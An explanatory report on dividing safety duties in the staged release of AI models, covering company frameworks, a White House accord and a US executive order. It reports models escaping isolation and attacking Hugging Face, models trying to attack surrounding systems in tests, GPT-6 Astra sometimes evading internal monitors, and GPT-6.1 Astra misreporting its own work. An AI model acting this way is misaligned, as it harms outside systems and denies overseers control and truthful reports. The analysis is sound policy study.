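# Dividing safety duties among developers, regulators and deployers in the staged release of AI models

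## What staged release is and which duties it divides

Staged release is the practice of giving access to an AI model in steps, with each step reaching more users or allowing more uses than the last. A company might let its own staff use a new model first, then government testers, then a few dozen selected organisations, and only then anyone with an account. The reason for releasing in steps is that some faults and dangerous abilities are found only when people use the model, and a fault found among fifty users usually does less harm than the same fault found among fifty million. A stage gate is the decision to let a model move to the next step, together with the evidence for that decision.

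For years companies ran such releases by themselves, but in June 2026 the US government took a direct part in one. According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the administration's request. An executive order had already called on certain AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Once a second body is involved in a release, someone has to decide who checks the model at each step and who may widen access to it.

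### Three forms of staging

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in four sizes, starting with the smallest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Staggering the releases gave OpenAI time to study the smaller models before deciding about the larger ones, and gave the public time to become more suspicious of what they read.

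OpenAI shared the research with four outside partners. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, a Middlebury Institute centre studied how terrorists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on ways of detecting its output. OpenAI gave its partners the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface for sampling text from the larger versions, or both. Its own staff monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. They acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to detect. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the largest one. This was effectively a stage gate, and OpenAI both set the criteria and judged whether they were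 met.

By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". The GPT-2 release is decent evidence that a company can organise a staged release, but poor evidence that staging prevents harm, because the monitoring found little harm at any model size and because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, motivated people could reproduce the model whether or not OpenAI released it.

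A developer can also keep the model the same and give a few users access first. This is the usual meaning now that companies offer many of their strongest models only through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's servers. *Staged release*, a post on the history of the term, says it has lost any precise definition since GPT-2 and now means releasing narrowly, fixing what goes wrong, and then widening the release. Some developers limit the functions instead of the users, for instance by withholding fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that hosting lets the developer update or shut down every instance while few people depend on the model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a version of staged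 release among its example safeguards. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises that version as API access for registered users, with wider access after successful monitoring.

The same post argues that a narrow first stage adds little if each new model is only slightly better than the last and the developer already tests well and catches misuse. It expected that to change once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That doubt is now dated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

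In the remaining form, the developer offers hosted access first and later releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The standard example of this going wrong is Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release in 2022, before the company planned to publish them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that users of the forum 4chan made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. ActuIA notes that the package included a filter for such images, but users could disable it.

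Accounts of Stable Diffusion's release usually omit its first stage. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes how researchers could obtain the weights on approval while more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The release was therefore partly a gated download. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems, because the developer cannot see whether recipients pass the files on. The developer also cannot recall the files afterwards.

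Solaiman's paper also sets out the scale that most later writers use to classify these forms. It has six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open access makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly, since it is more a way of moving through the other levels than a level of its own. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages in 2019 and is now downloadable.

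In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues later distinguished release, which is what a developer makes available, from access, which is what people can actually use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had open weights, but running it locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing more than $200,000. A cheap hosted version or a friendlier interface can therefore widen access a great deal without any decision to move the model to the next release stage, and the company that provides it need not be the developer.

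### Who does what

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) fairly criticizes this literature for treating release as a decision that a developer makes about its own interface. The paper proposes that regulators run the tiers, but parties other than developers and regulators could also run them.

The developer trains the model and is the first to offer it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work, products or services. A cloud platform hosts models, often from several developers, and sells access to them. Trusted partners are organisations selected to receive a model before the public does. Governments have regulators, who can issue orders, and testing bodies. The main testing bodies are CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Private verifiers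 check a developer's safety claims from outside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names four that OpenAI engaged in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under some proposals, governments would license such bodies as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government paper that draws on public comments, gives the basic reason for spreading the work. Developers know things about the model that nobody else does. Deployers know the setting, and some risks appear only there, or only after a deployer has altered the model. There are eight duties to hand out:

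- Testing capabilities, which means finding out what the model can do, above all for someone with bad intentions. How much an outsider learns depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access with minimal information, which might do for a minor update, from grey-box access with substantial information, for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information.
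- Testing safeguards, such as refusals and misuse filters. This is separate work, because a dangerous capability behind a strong filter and a mild one behind a weak filter call for different decisions.
- Choosing early recipients: which organisations get the model first, and for what purpose.
- Vetting customers, that is, confirming that applicants are who they claim to be and can keep the model secure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes this even for some downloadable models, with only credentialed researchers allowed the files, on the pattern of biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank.
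- Monitoring use, which is easiest for whoever runs the servers.
- Reporting incidents. Gipiškis and colleagues would have deployers report critical vulnerabilities to the developer and to regulators, so that other deployers hear of them too.
- Approving wider access, at each gate.
- Stopping or withdrawing the model when something goes wrong.

### Checking, deciding and stopping

Testing, monitoring and reporting are kinds of checking, while choosing recipients, admitting customers and approving the next stage are decisions. Stopping a release is a third power. A body can easily have one of these powers without the others.

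Checking a model takes access and skill and produces a finding, but somebody must still judge how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arguably the hardest step in the process, because it mixes moral and technical judgement. They argue that under the EU's AI Act the moral part should not rest with the developer's safety engineers or their managers alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates the roles within the company. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

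Apollo's work at OpenAI consists almost entirely of checking. Six of its people will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger Zvi describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and objects that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. His objection is fair, but fuller access would only improve Apollo's findings, and would not by itself give Apollo a say over any release.

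Stopping a release requires control of the servers, or legal authority over whoever controls them. It may also have to happen within hours, on evidence too thin to settle a gate decision. In the EU, deciding and stopping can fall to different parties. Under the Code of Practice, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it, the company assesses whether the risks are acceptable and decides whether to proceed. The European Commission does not approve the release, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the enforcement powers it would gain on 2 August 2026. Once a model's weights are public, no one can recall it, so the decision to publish them has to be right the first time.

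### One model, four stages

Suppose that a developer has trained a model called Larch, an invented example, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The weights never leave the servers of the developer and one cloud platform. Larch passes through four stages:

1. Internal use: the developer's engineers write code with it.
2. Government testers: CAISI and UK AISI examine it for a fixed period, the review window.
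3. Trusted partners: forty organisations, among them banks, a hospital group and the maintainers of widely used software, look for flaws in their own systems and repair them.
4. Public: anyone can open an account, and businesses build products on the model.

Three gates separate these stages. OpenAI's process adds a fourth, a safety review before employees may use a model at all. An Anthropic spokesperson gave the reason for taking the internal stage seriously, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*).

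| Duty | Internal use | Government testers | Trusted partners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capabilities | Developer, private verifiers | CAISI, UK AISI | Partners, private verifiers | Developer, outside researchers |
| Testing safeguards | Developer, private verifiers | CAISI, UK AISI or an IVO | Partners or an IVO | Developer, outside researchers |
| Choosing early recipients | Developer | Developer or government | Developer or government | No longer needed |
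| Vetting customers | No customers yet | No customers yet | Developer, cloud platform or government | Developer, cloud platform, deployers |
| Monitoring use | Developer | Developer, within limits the testers accept | Developer, cloud platform, partners | Developer, cloud platform, deployers |
| Reporting incidents | Developer, private verifiers | Developer, testers | Partners, cloud platform, developer | Deployers, cloud platform, developer, users |
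| Approving the next stage | Developer | Developer or regulator | Developer, regulator or an IVO | No further stage |
| Stopping or withdrawing | Developer | Developer | Developer or cloud platform, on a regulator's order if need be | Developer or cloud platform, on a regulator's order if need be; deployers within their own products |

Most of the argument concerns the cells that contain "or". The developer appears in every cell of the bottom row because it operates the servers that run Larch. If it had published the weights at the fourth stage, there would be nobody to name in the last cell.

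### The views that follow

There are five main views on how to divide these duties. The first is that the developer should decide when to widen access, because it knows the model best and can act fastest. The second is that government testers should examine the most capable models before access widens, because companies lack both classified knowledge of threats and a mandate to accept risks for everyone else. The third is that private bodies licensed by government should do the checking, in the hope that they will have more expertise than a ministry can hire and more independence than a company assessing itself. The fourth would add duties for deployers and cloud platforms, which see the customers and how they actually use the model. The fifth opposes withholding capable models from the public at all, because doing so concentrates power in the few who have them and leaves everyone else with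 weaker tools for defence.

These views conflict most sharply over the timing of reviews and the risks that reviews miss. On timing, the open questions are how long several bodies need to check one model, how much of that work could begin before the model is finished, and whether the release goes ahead (deemed clearance) or waits (default hold) if a review window closes with no decision. It is also unclear which risks nobody checks when each body sees only its own part of the evidence.

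## The case for letting developers decide each stage

Developers who want to decide when to widen access can still accept substantial outside testing. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI gave the authorities details of its partners and showed them the model's capabilities before launch. It objected to making that level of oversight permanent, arguing that businesses, security professionals and partners abroad would have to wait for tools they could use.

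The case for letting developers decide starts with their knowledge of the model. A developer has access to a model during training, before any outsider could test it. The developer can run versions of the model that almost never refuse a request, to see what it could do for someone who got past its filters. The developer can also examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect this activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators.

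The developer can also act quickly. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. No government testing body could work that fast from outside. Because the developer can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, it can launch with strict safeguards and loosen them as it learns.

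These are good arguments, but they support some of the developer's powers better than others. Speed matters a great deal for stopping a model but hardly at all for widening access, which is not urgent. The ability to reverse a release is also limited, because withdrawing a model does not take back a software exploit that someone has already built with it. OpenAI's own safety framework concentrates on harms that are immediate or that nobody can feasibly remedy, and later withdrawal helps least against those.

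An incident in the summer of 2026 weakened the claim about knowledge. Unreleased OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, OpenAI learned of the breach only after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since made a serious repair by extending the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

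### How a company framework works as a set of gates

Large developers publish safety frameworks to guide their release decisions. These set out in advance what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards become necessary, and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

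Each area has two thresholds, called High and Critical. For cybersecurity they are as follows:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
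| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards at this level must achieve |

Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has already chosen a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. A safeguards report then lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection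 against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. After reviewing this report, the group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes narrower conditions.

The group may count staged release as one of the safeguards. Under "trust-based access", OpenAI lists identity checks, limits on what particular users may do, and gradual deployment to more users with monitoring for abuse. A model already on sale may also have to go through the process again if the terms of access change substantially, such as when OpenAI allows fine-tuning or publishes the weights.

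The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This gives the company a clear chain of responsibility, which a release shared among five bodies might lack, but everyone in the chain below the board works for the chief executive.

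### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI put a model through the Critical gate for the first time in August and September 2026. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, including part of the work on its forthcoming model Astra. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering), and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test it.

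On 18 August a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure environment first. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation formal on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

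In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so readers cannot tell how close Astra came to falling short.

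On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity. It said at the launch that paying ChatGPT users, API customers and customers of two cloud platforms would get access within days. Subscribers who could not get in complained. Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the wait as poor service and said he hoped they could use the model by the weekend. A first stage of a few days could not have produced much evidence for deciding on the next.

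The more meaningful restriction was on what the model would do. The standard version refuses advanced security work, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw can be used), according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for that work, and planned to give more defenders access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. It accepted that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

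Under the framework, the advisory group should have assessed Astra, and Altman or his delegate should have approved the pause, the restart and the release, with the board able to overrule them. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its announcements, without naming who made these decisions, and does not give the advisory group's recommendation. It describes testing by outsiders but does not mention any approval by them.

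It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. The framework required a halt at Critical until the company had specified the safeguards for that level, and OpenAI continued some Astra work throughout August. In its defence, OpenAI had only said that Critical capability was possible, and by the time of the designation it had said that the safeguards must prevent malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems, and rapidly contain the model if it acted without authority. But it had not specified how well the safeguards must perform. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the company was judging its own compliance with rules it had written and was revising.

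### The release that OpenAI refused

At the end of September OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* put it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that she also described a tendency to take shortcuts, which people in the industry call laziness. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns.

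The company gave up a planned launch after people who used the model every day noticed it misreporting its own work. This is the best single piece of evidence for the developers' view. Such misreporting is not one of the framework's three areas of catastrophic risk, and an outside body looking for dangerous cyber skills could easily have missed it.

It is still one case, from an unusual month. OpenAI was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, it had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. It also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which probably made the delay easier to accept. The refusal shows that a developer under heavy scrutiny can stop itself from going ahead, but not how often one would do so when nobody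 is watching and a competitor is ahead.

### The White House accord

The US government endorsed much of the developers' position on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

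Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any faults. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both and make sure the company deals with any problems.

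The accord is voluntary, and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers gives an outsider the power to delay a release. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended, which is a narrower question than whether the public should have the model.

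At first the accord had no timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
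- Also by 31 January, it "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to hold companies to the accord, since anyone can ask on 1 January who the auditor is. The order is a little odd, however, because an auditor hired at the end of December could be at work for a month before the company needs to have minimum standards, which it will write itself. Some developers have also promised to go beyond an audit and admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with standing access inside the company.

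### Pledges and competitors

A company that sets its own safety conditions can also remove them. Anthropic provided the clearest example in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, had included a unilateral pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

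Developers reply that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead and the public will gain nothing. OpenAI's framework already allowed for this. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, says publicly that it is doing so, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

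The reply is reasonable, since a promise to stop regardless of what others do is a large sacrifice and may achieve little. But it also implies that the strictness of one company's release gate depends partly on its least careful serious competitor. That weakens the case for leaving the decision to each developer and strengthens the case for a rule that binds all of them, which no company can impose alone.

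### Outside checks by invitation

Independent reviewers have criticized the frameworks for making few firm commitments. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken largely from older safety-critical industries, and gave none of them more than 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a defined capability level at which the company would pause development. The blog AI Lab Watch reviewed OpenAI's framework the same year in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praising its clearer structure and new attention to models misbehaving inside the company. The blog's main complaint was that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, which made the document "not much of a commitment" in practice.

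The provisions on third-party checks have the same weakness. OpenAI commits to having outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". It will have outsiders attack the safeguards if it considers that warranted and can find good enough testers. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but is not required to. An outside evaluator who depends on the developer for an invitation has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody mentions it.

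Developers can answer that the arrangements have changed since 2025. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's transparency law for frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice, so it now documents under legal requirements part of what it used to promise voluntarily. The accord adds an auditor to the outside evaluators that OpenAI has already engaged. Developers can also defend their discretion on practical grounds, because qualified testers are scarce and a minor update does not need the same scrutiny as Astra. These changes improve the checking but leave the decision at each stage with the developer.

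### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of a regulator relying on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers appoint employees who carry out certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system with new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

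A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had seen a warning years earlier, in a 2012 simulator session. A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. Boeing did know its aircraft best, as the developers' argument would predict, but the knowledge stayed inside a company that was hurrying to compete with Airbus. The power to ground the fleet did not help in time either, because the planes kept flying after the first crash.

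Capacity is a strong argument for delegation. The FAA's acting head told senators in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. AI testing bodies would face the same difficulty, with fewer experts to recruit from. Developers can also point out that they can change a hosted model in minutes, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for about twenty months. They also publish bad news about their own products. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), released the day Astra launched, that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to try.

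That candour is real, and it is more than the FAA got from Boeing about the simulator session, but it is voluntary. A company can publish some awkward findings and withhold others. The comparison is also too favourable to AI developers in one respect, because Boeing's employees were applying safety rules that the FAA had written and Boeing could not change, while OpenAI's advisory group applies rules that OpenAI wrote.

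## The case for government testing before wider access

Supporters of government testing want a public body to test the most capable models before access widens, and a public authority that can hold a model back. They do not want companies to judge their own releases by their own rules. Even a company that understands its model better than anyone may be the wrong body to decide how much risk other people should bear. Supporters argue that only a government can combine secret knowledge of threats, authority over all competing developers, and legal power to stop a release.

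Secret knowledge matters most for cybersecurity. The danger from a model that can find software flaws depends partly on which flaws hostile states already exploit, and on how well banks, power stations and military networks would cope with new attacks. Intelligence agencies know some of this but cannot share all of it with a company's safety team. A government can also keep its tests useful by classifying them. Classified tests are much less likely than public ones to appear in a model's training data, a problem OpenAI worried about with GPT-6 Astra.

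Government testing would ease the competitive pressure that developers complain of if one public body had the authority to test every company against the same threshold. Each company would then lose less by waiting and would not have to rely on its rivals' promises. If the testers find a serious problem and the developer disagrees and wants to release the model anyway, an auditor can publish a damning report, but only a state can stop the release.

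Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that such abilities then spread. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step, but that governments would then need to ensure that safety standards existed, require developers to register and report their work, and enforce compliance, perhaps through licences. The US government has since adopted voluntary testing and rejected licences.

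Supporters often point to other industries. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and that Boeing cannot certify its own planes. Drugs are the better comparison, because aviation regulators rely on private checking, as the 737 MAX showed. But drug approval depends on a statute, published requirements for evidence and a large permanent staff, while government testing of AI in the United States developed much more informally.

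### From access agreements to an executive order

In 2023, leading developers promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before public release. A small Commerce Department unit, now called CAISI, then made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. CAISI now has access agreements with five developers, but none of these agreements gives it a say over a release.

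Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, increased the pressure for firmer oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it. On 11 May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump to praise a reported plan to screen frontier models before public release. The group argued that Mythos showed why the country had to move beyond voluntary oversight led by developers.

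Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a revised version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the versions. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

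The cut from 90 days to 30 was a real concession, given how quickly developers now replace their models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days after it released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between them. Little else changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the government would still set the standard and help choose who gets early access.

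### What the order sets up

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the official text. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies.
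3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get early access.

The partner stage is meant to help defenders. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. If that works, operators of essential systems will have time to fix flaws before attackers can buy the same model.

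A developer can decline to take part at any step. The section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The White House's account of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents this as a deliberate break with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

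The refusal limits only what agencies may build under that section, and the order's general provisions preserve any authority they already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which showed that the government could interrupt a release without a licensing scheme. Developers deciding whether to join a voluntary framework therefore know that the officials inviting them have other powers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance.

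Putting the NSA in charge of the threshold also has a drawback. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a significant choice to give an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI. The NSA has the expertise and classified knowledge that supporters of government testing value, but it also breaks into foreign networks. Three days after the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that wants to use a model can still test it well, but its interest in early access may not match the public's interest in a careful release.

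Models are designated only for their cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Nor would a model qualify for misreporting its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for hackers.

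### What the 30 days come before

The order provides for government access to models for up to 30 days before developers plan to release them "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters considered the government a trusted partner too, and the first to get access. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, for example, refers to government review "30 days before releasing them to the public". Reuters described the provision correctly in a report that TechCentral carried.

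In the Larch example, the 30 days would fall while CAISI and the other government testers had the model, before the forty banks, hospitals and software maintainers received it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, read the order the same way. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, they explain that under the order, a narrower release to trusted partners would follow the government's access period, rather than an immediate public release.

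The order sets no length for the partner stage, so it would allow a model to spend 30 days with the government and another two months with partners before the public gets access. The wait could also be much shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and the government may finish in a week.

The order also sets no test for the step that most people care about, moving a model from trusted partners to the public, though it does provide for a test before trusted partners get the model. It assigns nobody to decide on public release, so the developer decides by default. The framework that the agencies finished in August may deal with this, but the administration had not published it by early September. In June, when the framework was still unfinished, OpenAI and the government had to settle the question for GPT-5.6 between themselves.

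### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The main events then took about two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Altman tells staff that the release will begin with a small group of partners. He also discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. |
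| 25 June | Altman writes to staff that the government will approve each customer during the preview. |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens the limited preview and shares the partners' participation with the government. |
| 7 July | A source tells Axios that the administration has agreed to a broad launch. OpenAI announces the date that night. |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public. |

Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the preview would be limited to 20 partners, some of whom would get access through Amazon's cloud platform. A source said Lutnick spoke to Altman to make sure that agencies across the government had examined the model and signed off on it.

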